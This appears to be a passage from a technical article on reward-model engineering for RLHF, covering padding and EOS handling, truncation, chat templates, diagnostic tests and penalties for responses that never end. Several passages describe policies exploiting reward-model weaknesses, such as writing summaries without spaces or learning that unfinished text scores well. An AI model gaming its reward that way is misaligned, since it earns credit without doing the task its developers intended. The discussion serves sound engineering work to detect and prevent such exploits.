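| Two-turn chat, EOS reused as padding | Hello (1) | ? (4) | Lima (5) |
| Unterminated response | of (6) | of (6) | of (6) |

All three rules work on the right-padded row. They also select "of" in the unterminated response, which is the correct token for a last-token readout.

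### Left padding

With left padding, the mask-sum rule reads too early by the number of padding tokens. The example has two padding tokens, so the rule selects "Lima" instead of EOS. The longest text in a batch has no padding and gets the right score, but shorter texts get scores from positions that are too early, so a response's score depends on which other responses share its batch. If a row has at least as many padding tokens as real ones, the rule selects a padding token. That token comes before the text, so the causal mask prevents its hidden state from depending on the text.

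The first-padding rule finds the right position in the left-padded row only because Python treats index −1 as the last slot. The first padding token is in slot 0, so stepping back one slot gives −1. When a row has padding on both sides, the same arithmetic selects a padding token.

Padding on both sides is common in reinforcement learning, where code such as Huang and colleagues' joins a left-padded prompt to a right-padded response. The first-padding rule works on these rows if it searches only the response. A 2024 script from vwxyzjn, the GitHub account that hosts Huang and colleagues' code, does this by using the prompt's length as an offset. In the example, if the prompt fills slots 0 to 2, the first padding token after it is in slot 6, and stepping back one slot gives the EOS token in slot 5.

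The script also renumbers the positions so that the first real token counts as position 0. This matters for models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page advises padding on the right for that reason. Without renumbering, "Peru" in the left-padded row would get the vector for position 2, and the model would compute different hidden states for the same text even if the code read the correct slot.

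When the code handles both steps correctly, the layout makes almost no difference. Huang and colleagues scored their dataset of demonstration summaries with their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model under both layouts, and the average scores differed by −0.000544. The standard deviation of the model's scores on validation data is about 1.9, roughly 3,500 times the size of that difference. An average can hide larger differences that cancel out, but differences caused by a code error would rarely cancel this closely.

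A reward model can receive left-padded rows by accident if a developer prepares its input with a tokeniser that was set to pad on the left for generation. Generation needs left padding, but Hugging Face's tokenisers pad on the right by default. A user in the forum thread *The effect of padding_side* found that with right padding the model continued the shorter of two prompts incorrectly, and that padding on the left fixed it.

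Another way to avoid the problem is to use the same padding layout everywhere. *Padding in NeMo RL*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's reinforcement learning library, describes right padding for all operations, including generation, where new tokens overwrite the padding after each prompt. Each row's real tokens then start at slot 0, so the number of real tokens is enough to locate the last one.

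### EOS reused as padding

Many language models come without a padding token. GPT-2's default configuration leaves the setting empty, and Llama 2's original code set it to −1, which isn't a vocabulary entry. Hugging Face advises Llama 2 users to add a padding token and enlarge the embedding table. Reusing the end-of-sequence (EOS) token for padding takes one line of code and leaves the model unchanged. Huang and colleagues call this common practice but advise against it.

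When code identifies padding by its ID, reusing EOS as the padding token makes the code treat the real EOS as padding. In the single-turn example, all three rules select the full stop instead. In the two-turn chat, they select three different wrong tokens. The first-padding rule makes the worst error because it treats the EOS after "Hello" as the start of the padding and reads the score in the first turn. The causal mask prevents the hidden state there from depending on later tokens, so every possible answer to the second question gets the same score. GRPO would then give all of those answers an advantage of zero.

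Hiding the EOS token affects mean pooling less than last-token scoring. In the earlier example "It is Lima.", it lowers the mean over the response from −0.6 to −1.0 and the last-token score from 1.0 to −0.2. In a 200-token response, losing one token would barely change the mean.

Reusing EOS for padding does not always reduce accuracy. The code may select the last word in both training and use, and Cheng and colleagues found that reading the score there worked better than reading it at EOS on LLaMA-7B. However, the score then no longer depends on whether the response ended. In the earlier prime-number example, a list that ends one number short gets the same score as one that could still continue.

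The problem is worse when only one side reuses EOS for padding. Setting the padding ID to EOS in Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter reward model lowers the score of the summary traced earlier from 0.65 to 0.24, without any warning.

Code can avoid these errors without a new token if it doesn't infer padding from IDs. When the tokeniser adds the padding, its attention mask has a one for the real EOS and zeros for the copies after it. With that mask, the mask-sum rule selects the real EOS in both examples that reuse EOS as padding. A 2026 change to Transformers, *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, follows the same principle. The library used to warn about right padding whenever a row ended with the padding ID, which caused false alarms for models such as Qwen3, whose padding token shares its ID with another special token. It now checks the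 attention mask when there is one.

### Why the same shortcut stops a model from ending its text

Reusing EOS as padding can also damage the policy before reinforcement learning starts. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each next token, and the code excludes padding from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. If EOS and padding have the same ID and the code excludes every token with that ID, it also excludes the real EOS at the end of each response. For the response "Lima." followed by EOS, the model is then trained to predict "." after "Lima" but not EOS after ".", so it doesn't learn to stop.

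Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained without a separate padding token often keeps generating text, which could worsen the tendency of RLHF models to write long responses. When they used a separate padding token, their final models always learned to end their summaries.

In the Hugging Face forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, one user had fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on texts that included EOS tokens. The loss fell steadily, but the model always generated text up to the length limit. Another user with the problem traced it to their own use of EOS as the padding token, which the library's standard batching code masks in the training targets. Replies suggested adding a new padding token or using different batching code.

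The same line of code can therefore produce a policy that rarely emits EOS and a reward model whose score doesn't depend on whether EOS is present.

### The Hugging Face classification classes

Developers often build reward models with the Transformers library's sequence-classification classes, with the output size set to one. Each class puts a linear head on a language model, computes a score at every position, and returns one of them. According to its documentation, GPT-2's class uses the last non-padding token in each row if the configuration defines a padding ID. Otherwise, it takes the last value in the row.

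The source code is stricter than that description. In the shared class that Hugging Face (2025) provides for many models, a batch of more than one row raises an error if the configuration has no padding ID. With a single row, the class reads the last position. It also reads the last position, and prints a warning, when the caller passes embedding vectors instead of token IDs, because it can't recognise padding in them.

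Developers set a padding ID to avoid the error on larger batches, and many choose EOS. This choice can change the score of a response that has no padding. For example, the class reads the score for "Peru ? Lima . EOS" at EOS when no padding ID is set, but at the full stop when the padding ID is EOS.

The class finds the read position by comparing token IDs with the padding ID in the model's configuration. It uses the attention mask only inside the transformer, so a correct mask from the tokeniser doesn't prevent a wrong read position. For example, if a developer adds a new padding token to the tokeniser but leaves EOS as the padding ID in the configuration, the class treats the new token as real text and reads the score at the last padding slot.

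The library adopted the rightmost rule in early 2025. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) first corrected Google's Gemma models, then most of the library's other sequence-classification classes. According to a comment in the current code, taking the rightmost real token handles padding on either side.

More than a year later, the class for BioGPT, a biomedical language model, still used the old mask-sum rule. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* replaced it in June 2026. According to Sun, BioGPT was the last of the library's left-to-right models to use the rule, and under left padding the class returned wrong scores and a wrong training loss without any error. Newer classes are less likely to be missed because they share code. For example, Hugging Face's *Add ForSequenceClassification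 heads for the OLMo family* (2026) gave three generations of OLMo models the shared class, which already covered Gemma, Qwen and GLM models.

These fixes don't apply to reward models that come with their own code, such as InternLM2-Reward, or to programs that pin an older version of the library. Serving software can also have its own rule for choosing the position. vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, describes its GPT-2 classifier as using the last token. If that means the literal last token of the text, vLLM will read the score at EOS, while a Hugging Face class that uses EOS as padding will read it at the last word.

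### Truncated reward-model inputs

A length limit on the reward model's input can cut off the token where the head reads the score. Suppose the limit is 512 tokens, the prompt has 450, and the two responses in a preference pair have 40 and 200, including EOS. Truncating on the right leaves room for 62 response tokens. The short response fits, so the head reads its score at EOS, but the long one is cut after its 62nd token, and the head reads the score there instead.

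In training, this unintentionally makes the comparison depend on length. If the annotator preferred the long response, the loss raises the head's output at a word in mid-sentence and lowers it at the short response's EOS. If annotators usually prefer longer responses, the model can learn to score cut-off text higher than finished text.

Right truncation is worst when the prompt alone fills the length limit. Both responses are then cut off entirely, leaving two identical rows, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.69 whichever response the annotator chose, and the gradients for the two rows cancel, so the pair contributes nothing to training. In an accuracy test, the tie counts as right or wrong depending on how the code compares equal numbers.

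Truncating on the left keeps the EOS token and the end of the response, but the long response in the example loses the first 138 tokens of its prompt. The short response keeps its whole prompt, so the model scores the two responses against different versions of the prompt. In a chat, the missing part could be the system instructions or the question itself. If a response is longer than the limit, truncation removes its entire prompt and the model scores the response alone.

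Huang and colleagues avoid both problems by shortening the prompt to its own limit before they add the response. Their prompts contain the name of a Reddit forum, a title, a post, and the marker "TL;DR:", which prompts the model to summarise. If a prompt exceeds 512 tokens, the code removes the last paragraph of the post. In their example, this reduces a prompt from 519 tokens to 449 and leaves the title and marker intact. The reward model then scores every response to a prompt against the same shortened text, and a long response can't displace any of it. However, the removed paragraph may contain something a good summary should mention.

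Right truncation removes the EOS token if the code appends it before cutting the text. Appending EOS after truncation lets the head read the right kind of token, but the head then scores an incomplete response as if it were finished.

### Chat templates that change the last token

A chat template can move the read position even when no tokens are missing and the padding is correct. If the template puts a newline after the end-of-turn token, a last-token readout selects the newline unless a reward token follows it. If the training data included that newline but the scoring code omits it, the head reads the end-of-turn token, where it was never trained to produce a score. Both tokens follow the response, so under a causal mask their hidden states can depend on all of it, and the error may be smaller than if the head read a word in mid-sentence. But training didn't require the head to give the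 same score at both positions.

A tokeniser can append EOS after the template has already closed the turn, which makes EOS the last real token. If EOS is also the padding token, the Hugging Face class skips it and reads the end-of-turn token instead. In the forum thread about GPT-2, one user reported a related problem with Gemma 2, which produced only EOS after fine-tuning until the user stopped the tokeniser from adding EOS automatically.

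Templates also have an option that opens a new assistant turn so the model can write a reply. If it stays on while a reward model scores a finished conversation, the last real tokens belong to an empty turn after the response. The hidden state there still depends on the response, but the format doesn't match the one used in training.

### Tests that catch these errors

The simplest test is to score the same response alone and in a batch with longer texts, once with padding on the left and once on the right. A script by vwxyzjn runs a similar test on a 1-billion-parameter reward model. It scores four summaries with right padding, then with left-padded prompts and right-padded responses, and then two of them in a smaller batch. The scores should agree except for small rounding differences. Reading the wrong position usually changes the score much more. In Huang and colleagues' trace, reading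 one token before EOS changed the score by 0.41, and reading two tokens before it changed the score by 2.48.

A user's 2026 *Bug Report* on Gemma 4 applies the same idea to generation. Its script compares the model's outputs for a prompt run alone with those for the same prompt under other conditions, then reports the largest difference and whether the most likely next token changed. The equivalent check for a reward model is whether the winner of any preference pair changes.

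Comparing batches can't detect an error that occurs every time. If EOS is the padding token, the Hugging Face class selects the full stop in "Peru ? Lima . EOS" with or without padding, so the scores match. A developer can also catch such errors by printing the token at the read position for a few hundred real inputs and counting the results. If the reward model was trained to read at EOS, every printed token should be EOS. Ordinary words suggest truncated inputs or EOS reused as padding, and newlines suggest a template mismatch. The count is worth repeating on responses generated during reinforcement learning, because they are padded differently from the training data.

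Some checks need only a pair of scores.

| Change to the input | Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the EOS token | The score changes | The code skips EOS because it has the padding ID |
| Replace the final answer in a long chat | The score changes | The code reads an earlier turn |
| Put different answers after a prompt near the length limit | The scores differ | Truncation removed both answers |
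| Score the same text with the training code and the serving software | The scores match, apart from rounding | The two use different templates or position rules |

Code that relies on the mask-sum rule should also raise an error if a row doesn't start with a real token or has a gap between real tokens. The check takes almost no compute, so it can run on every batch, even during a long training run. An earlier version of NVIDIA's padding page mentions utilities that verify right padding.

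## Penalties for responses that never end

During reinforcement learning, the policy sometimes reaches its length limit before it emits EOS, which makes the reward model's score unreliable. If some kinds of unfinished text happen to score highly, the policy will learn to write more of them.

Policies find weaknesses of this kind. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the policy learned to write summaries without spaces between words. Those runs earned more reward during training, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

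Training can also push policies toward the length limit. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the company's annotators tended to prefer longer summaries and that its models "converged to the longest allowable length". A policy that never learned to emit EOS, for instance because its developer reused EOS as padding, will reach the limit almost every time.

Many developers therefore change the score of an unterminated response before the policy trains on it, a practice known as the EOS trick.

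### Cutting at the first EOS

Huang and colleagues' code cuts each 53-token sample at the first EOS, then scores the result with the reward model. If the sample has no EOS, the code replaces the score with −1.

Suppose the limit is eight tokens and the policy samples "It is Lima . EOS The capital of". The code keeps the first five tokens, replaces the other three with padding, and reads the score at EOS. If the policy samples "The capital of Peru is the city of", the response has no EOS and gets −1.

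Sampling to the 53-token limit wastes 21 tokens after EOS for a 32-token summary, the median length of the preferred summaries in the preference data. The limit comes from the longest human-written reference summary in the fine-tuning data. The reward model's training pairs contain responses of up to 169 tokens, so a summary that reaches the limit is unusual for the reward model only because it has no EOS token.

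Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the trick. It gives every response a defined reward, and it encourages the policy to write concisely.

### The rule in OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 work

The constant −1 goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an OpenAI paper that trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on human comparisons. The penalty depended on a period or newline rather than EOS. When the task was to continue a story in a certain style, the policy wrote 24 tokens, and a continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24 got a fixed reward of −1. In the summarisation tasks, the policy wrote up to 75 tokens and needed a newline between tokens 55 and 75.

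These rules set a minimum length as well as a maximum. A continuation that ends its only sentence at token 10 gets −1, just like one that never ends a sentence. Ziegler and colleagues call the period a crude stand-in for the end of a sentence. They chose it because it was easy to build into the training loop.

They also applied the test when they collected human judgements. If a sample had no period in the required window, they drew another, so annotators only compared samples that passed. The reward model therefore never trained on text that would receive the penalty.

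The 2019 paper states this rule, and Huang and colleagues traced it through OpenAI's published code in an earlier blog post. The code cuts the text at the first period at or after token 16, runs the reward model on the result, and replaces the score if the test fails.

The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's 2020 summarisation model. Huang and colleagues noticed that its summaries always had fewer than 48 tokens and ended in EOS. They "suspect" that OpenAI sampled 48 tokens, cut them at EOS, and replaced the score with −1 if there was no EOS, as in 2019. They inferred this from the model's behaviour and parts of its code.

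Their two accounts of the 2020 code also differ. The paper describes a policy that keeps sampling after EOS and a reward model that reads its score at EOS, while the blog post describes code that stops sampling at EOS and reads the score one position earlier. If the blog post is right, the 2020 reward model was trained to read its score at ordinary words, and the argument that a response without EOS has an undefined score is weaker for that model.

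Either way, the observed lengths fit a penalty. If annotators prefer longer summaries and unterminated ones lose points, a policy should learn to write almost up to the limit and then stop. OpenAI's description of its models is consistent with this but doesn't mention a penalty.

### Replacing, subtracting and multiplying

Later implementations differ in how they change the score. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) set the reward of a truncated response to "a large negative number (e.g., -10.0)". They compared their PPO code with four other published versions, none of which used this penalty.

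TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, has changed how it penalizes responses that never end. Hugging Face's 2024 documentation page *PPOv2 Trainer* describes a setting called `non_eos_penalty`, which replaces the score with a constant that the user supplies as `penalty_reward_value`. The current page, *PPO Trainer*, instead recommends `missing_eos_penalty`, which it describes as subtracting a constant from the score.

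The new setting has to be positive. Without this rule, a developer who carried over −1 from the old setting would subtract −1, which would add 1 to the score of every unterminated response.

NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* describes a third method, the "stop properly" penalty. The penalty multiplies the reward of a truncated response by a coefficient between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the reward and 1 leaves it unchanged.

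| Implementation | Which responses it affects | What happens to the score | Constant | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | No period between tokens 16 and 24 | Replaced | −1 | Throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | No newline between tokens 55 and 75 | Replaced | −1 | Throughout training |
| Huang and colleagues | No EOS in 53 tokens | Replaced | −1 | Throughout training |
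| Ivison and colleagues | Truncated, with a limit of 1,024 tokens | Replaced | For example −10 | Throughout training |
| Hugging Face, older trainer | No EOS | Replaced | Set by the user | Only if the user turns it on |
| Hugging Face, current trainer | No EOS | Constant subtracted | 1.0 in the examples | Only if the user sets a value |
| NVIDIA, ProRLv2 example | Length limit reached without EOS | Multiplied | 0.0 in the example | On in the example configuration |

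### One prompt under different penalties

The choice between these methods can change which response the policy learns to prefer. Huang and colleagues print several summaries of the same Reddit post, with scores from their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The post is from a man who has fallen for a friend while living with his girlfriend.

The training-loss example used two of these scores, −3.42 for the fine-tuned model's summary and −1.66 for the human-written reference, both of which end in EOS. The base model, without fine-tuning, repeated variations of "You're in a relationship" until it reached the limit, and scored −6.72. A model trained with DPO, a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model, scored 1.35. Its summary is complete and sensible but appears in the paper without an EOS token. The example below treats it as unterminated, although this isn't confirmed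 in the paper.

| Treatment of unterminated responses | Reference (finished) | Fine-tuned (finished) | DPO (no EOS) | Base (no EOS) | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66 | −3.42 | 1.35 | −6.72 | DPO, reference, fine-tuned, base |
| Replace with −1 | −1.66 | −3.42 | −1 | −1 | DPO and base tied, reference, fine-tuned |
| Replace with −10 | −1.66 | −3.42 | −10 | −10 | Reference, fine-tuned, DPO and base tied |
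| Subtract 1 | −1.66 | −3.42 | 0.35 | −7.72 | DPO, reference, fine-tuned, base |
| Subtract 10 | −1.66 | −3.42 | −8.65 | −16.72 | Reference, fine-tuned, DPO, base |
| Multiply by 0 | −1.66 | −3.42 | 0 | 0 | DPO and base tied, reference, fine-tuned |

Replacing the score with −1 raises the base model's repetitive text by 5.72 points and places it above both finished summaries. Replacing it with −10 puts both unterminated responses last, as intended, but gives them the same score even though one is a good summary and the other is useless. Subtracting 1 from the score leaves the order unchanged.

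Multiplication fails here because the scores are negative. With a coefficient of 0.5, the base model's −6.72 becomes −3.36, just above the fine-tuned summary's score. The method is safe when rewards can't fall below zero, as when a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, but not with a typical reward model.

### Setting the constant against the score scale

When the code replaces an unfinished response's score with a constant *c*, the policy gets a higher reward by not finishing whenever the expected score of a finished response is below *c*. The same constant can be strict for one reward model and generous for another, depending on the scores each one gives.

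Ziegler and colleagues set the penalty score at −1. They had normalised their reward model so that samples from the original language model had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1, so the penalty was one standard deviation below the original model's average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of the original model's samples would score lower. The penalty becomes relatively harsher as the policy's average score rises during training.

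Huang and colleagues kept the constant but changed the scale, because they centred the reference summaries' scores on 0 without adjusting the spread. On validation data, the standard deviation of the scores was about 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 for their 1-, 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models. If the reference summaries' scores have a similar spread and are roughly normal, between 23% and 30% of them would be below −1. The fine-tuned policy learned to imitate those summaries, so at least as large a share of its own summaries probably score below −1 at the start of training.

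On prompts like the Reddit post, such a policy would gain 2.42 points by never ending its summary, because it would get −1 instead of −3.42. The KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. If the frozen reference model ends 99% of its summaries within the limit, the closest policy that never ends one has a KL divergence of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 from it. With Huang and colleagues' β of 0.05, the penalty is only 0.23 points.

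The final models still learned to end their summaries despite this incentive, probably because PPO raised the scores of finished summaries well above −1. For example, the PPO summary of the same post scored 2.87.

A constant of −10 would be more than five standard deviations below the average score of the reference summaries for the largest of these reward models, so almost no finished response would score lower. Ivison and colleagues needed a margin like this because they didn't normalise their scores. They note that reward models' output ranges can differ widely, but they found that their PPO runs were robust to the differences.

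Many algorithms subtract the average reward and then divide by the standard deviation, so giving an unterminated response a very low constant score shrinks the differences between all the others. For example, if three finished responses to a prompt score 2, 1 and 0 and a fourth is unterminated, the fourth's very low score brings the normalized scores of the first three closer together.

| Constant for the unterminated response | Score 2 becomes | Score 1 becomes | Score 0 becomes | Unterminated becomes |
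|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| −10 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.36 | −1.71 |

With a penalty of −10, training pushes the policy toward the worst finished response as well as the best, and the gap between them falls from 1.79 to 0.42. From that batch, the policy mostly learns to finish its responses and little about writing well.

A developer can choose the constant *c* by scoring a few hundred finished responses from the initial policy and setting *c* a little below the lowest score. This ranks unterminated responses last without widening the range of rewards more than necessary. The developer has to repeat the scoring whenever the reward model changes.

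If a constant is subtracted from the score, the policy gains by not finishing when the head's output at the last word exceeds the finished response's score by more than that constant. Outputs before EOS were almost always negative in Huang and colleagues' reward models, so subtracting 1 may usually be enough there. But training doesn't force those outputs to be negative, so a policy could still find text that scores well at an untrained position. Replacing the score removes this risk because the head's output is no longer used.

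### Forcing an EOS into the last position

Code can instead replace the last token of an unterminated response with an EOS token. The reward head then reads a token it was trained to score, so the code doesn't need a constant penalty.

However, as with an EOS appended to a truncated input, the reward model then scores the response as if it were finished. Its training pairs may contain few responses that break off abruptly and are followed by an EOS.

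The forced token also causes a problem in the policy update. The policy didn't sample this EOS. If the code treats it as a sampled action, a high score would train the policy to emit EOS at the length limit, whatever it was writing. Excluding the forced token from the update avoids this, but PPO assigns the whole score to the final token, so the code must also move the score to the last token the policy sampled.

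### What the penalty teaches the policy

Because response lengths vary, a policy whose typical answer fits within the limit will still sometimes overrun, so the penalty pushes it towards answers well below the limit. If a policy's finished summaries score 2.87 on average and 5% of its responses overrun, scoring the overruns −1 puts its overall average 0.19 points below that, and scoring them −10 puts it 0.64 points below. Huang and colleagues count conciseness as a benefit, and it may be one for short summaries, but the same pressure can remove useful content when a question needs a long answer.

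Replacing the score also gives good and bad unfinished answers the same reward. In the Reddit example, the DPO summary drops 2.35 points to −1, the same score as the repetitive text. If every response to a prompt is unterminated, they all get the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. Subtracting a constant instead preserves the differences between unterminated responses, but the deduction cancels out when every response to the prompt receives it.

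PPO adds another difficulty because the penalty arrives at the final token, which is usually just wherever the length limit cut the response off. The model made the mistake earlier, at each point where it could have ended the response and didn't. PPO assigns credit using generalised advantage estimation, which measures how much each token changed the expected reward and passes that change back to earlier tokens, with a decay factor λ for each step. Both Huang and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

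Suppose the value model predicted a final reward of 2 just before the last token and the response got −10. The prediction error is −12. A token 14 positions earlier receives 0.95^14 ≈ 0.49 of that error, or −5.9, and a token 100 positions earlier receives −0.07. In a response of 1,024 tokens, the penalty therefore has almost no direct effect on most of the tokens. The value model can fix this over time if it learns to lower its prediction as the length limit approaches, because the tokens where the prediction falls are then penalized.

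The update also teaches the policy to emit EOS only indirectly. When PPO lowers the probability of the word that the policy sampled, it raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If EOS has a probability of 0.2 at that position, its logit increases substantially, but if its probability is 0.0001, the increase is 2,000 times smaller. The trick therefore works best on a policy that already ends some of its responses, and poorly on one that never learned to emit EOS during fine-tuning.

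### Does the penalty help?

The papers that use the penalty don't isolate its effect in their main experiments. Ivison and colleagues varied the reward model, the KL coefficient and the batch size, among other things. Huang and colleagues' policies learned to end their summaries, but they had also learned to emit EOS during fine-tuning, so the penalty may have contributed little. Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch, and found that it made summaries shorter. Studies of length therefore have to separate the effect of whitening from that of the penalty.

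Two Hugging Face documentation pages come closest to comparing the two methods. With the trainer that replaces the score, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO was preferred to the reference summaries 52.8% of the time, up from 34.4% for the fine-tuned model it started from. With the trainer that subtracts 1.0, the figures were 64.7% and 33.0%. The second gain is larger, but the judge changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini, so this isn't evidence that subtraction is better.

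A useful experiment would train the same policy with no penalty, with replacement at two constants, and with subtraction, using several random seeds for each. It should report the share of unterminated responses during training, along with their quality and length. TRL already logs the number of EOS tokens generated, which gives a rough measure of that share.

### Truncated responses in training on long reasoning

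Much recent training uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code the model wrote. No reward head has to read a score at a particular token, so the score is defined even if the response never ends. Truncation is still common because responses can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer.

A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer usually fails the check and gets no reward, so a separate penalty often changes nothing. The penalty matters when the response already contains the correct answer but the policy keeps writing until the limit. NVIDIA's example sets the "stop properly" coefficient to 0.0, so such a response gets the same reward as a wrong one.

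In GRPO, a reward of zero still pushes the policy away from the response. Suppose one of four responses to a prompt is correct, one is wrong and two are truncated. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25, before any further rescaling. Every token of a truncated response gets that −0.25, even if the first half was sound. The policy learns to attempt long reasoning less often, even on hard problems that need it.

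When every response to a prompt is truncated, all the rewards are zero. NVIDIA's recipe includes dynamic sampling, which keeps only prompts whose responses earned different rewards, so it drops these prompts. The problems that most need a longer length limit may therefore contribute nothing to training.

DAPO, a 2025 method for training on long reasoning, applies a gradual penalty near the limit instead. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reproduces its settings, with a limit of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096. For a response of T tokens that stays within the limit, the deduction is

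max(0, (T − 16,384)/4,096)

A response of 16,384 tokens or fewer loses nothing, one of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5, and one that reaches the limit loses 1. The deduction depends only on length, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 even if it finishes. In return, the penalty increases gradually before the limit rather than applying all at once there.

The same TRL configuration also excludes truncated responses from the loss, so the policy is neither rewarded nor punished for them. This avoids penalizing good reasoning that ran out of space, but it also removes the direct pressure to finish. The length deduction then applies only to responses that finish in the last 4,096 tokens. The advantage of a correct response also depends on whether truncated responses count towards the group average. In the example with four responses, it is 0.75 if the two truncated ones count and 0.5 if they don't.

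NVIDIA's library supports both the multiplied penalty and DAPO's gradual one, but not in the same run. If a developer sets the "stop properly" coefficient, the code applies the multiplied penalty and skips the gradual one without warning, even if both are configured. NVIDIA also advises developers to watch the truncation rate and, if it is high, to raise the length limit or relax the penalty.
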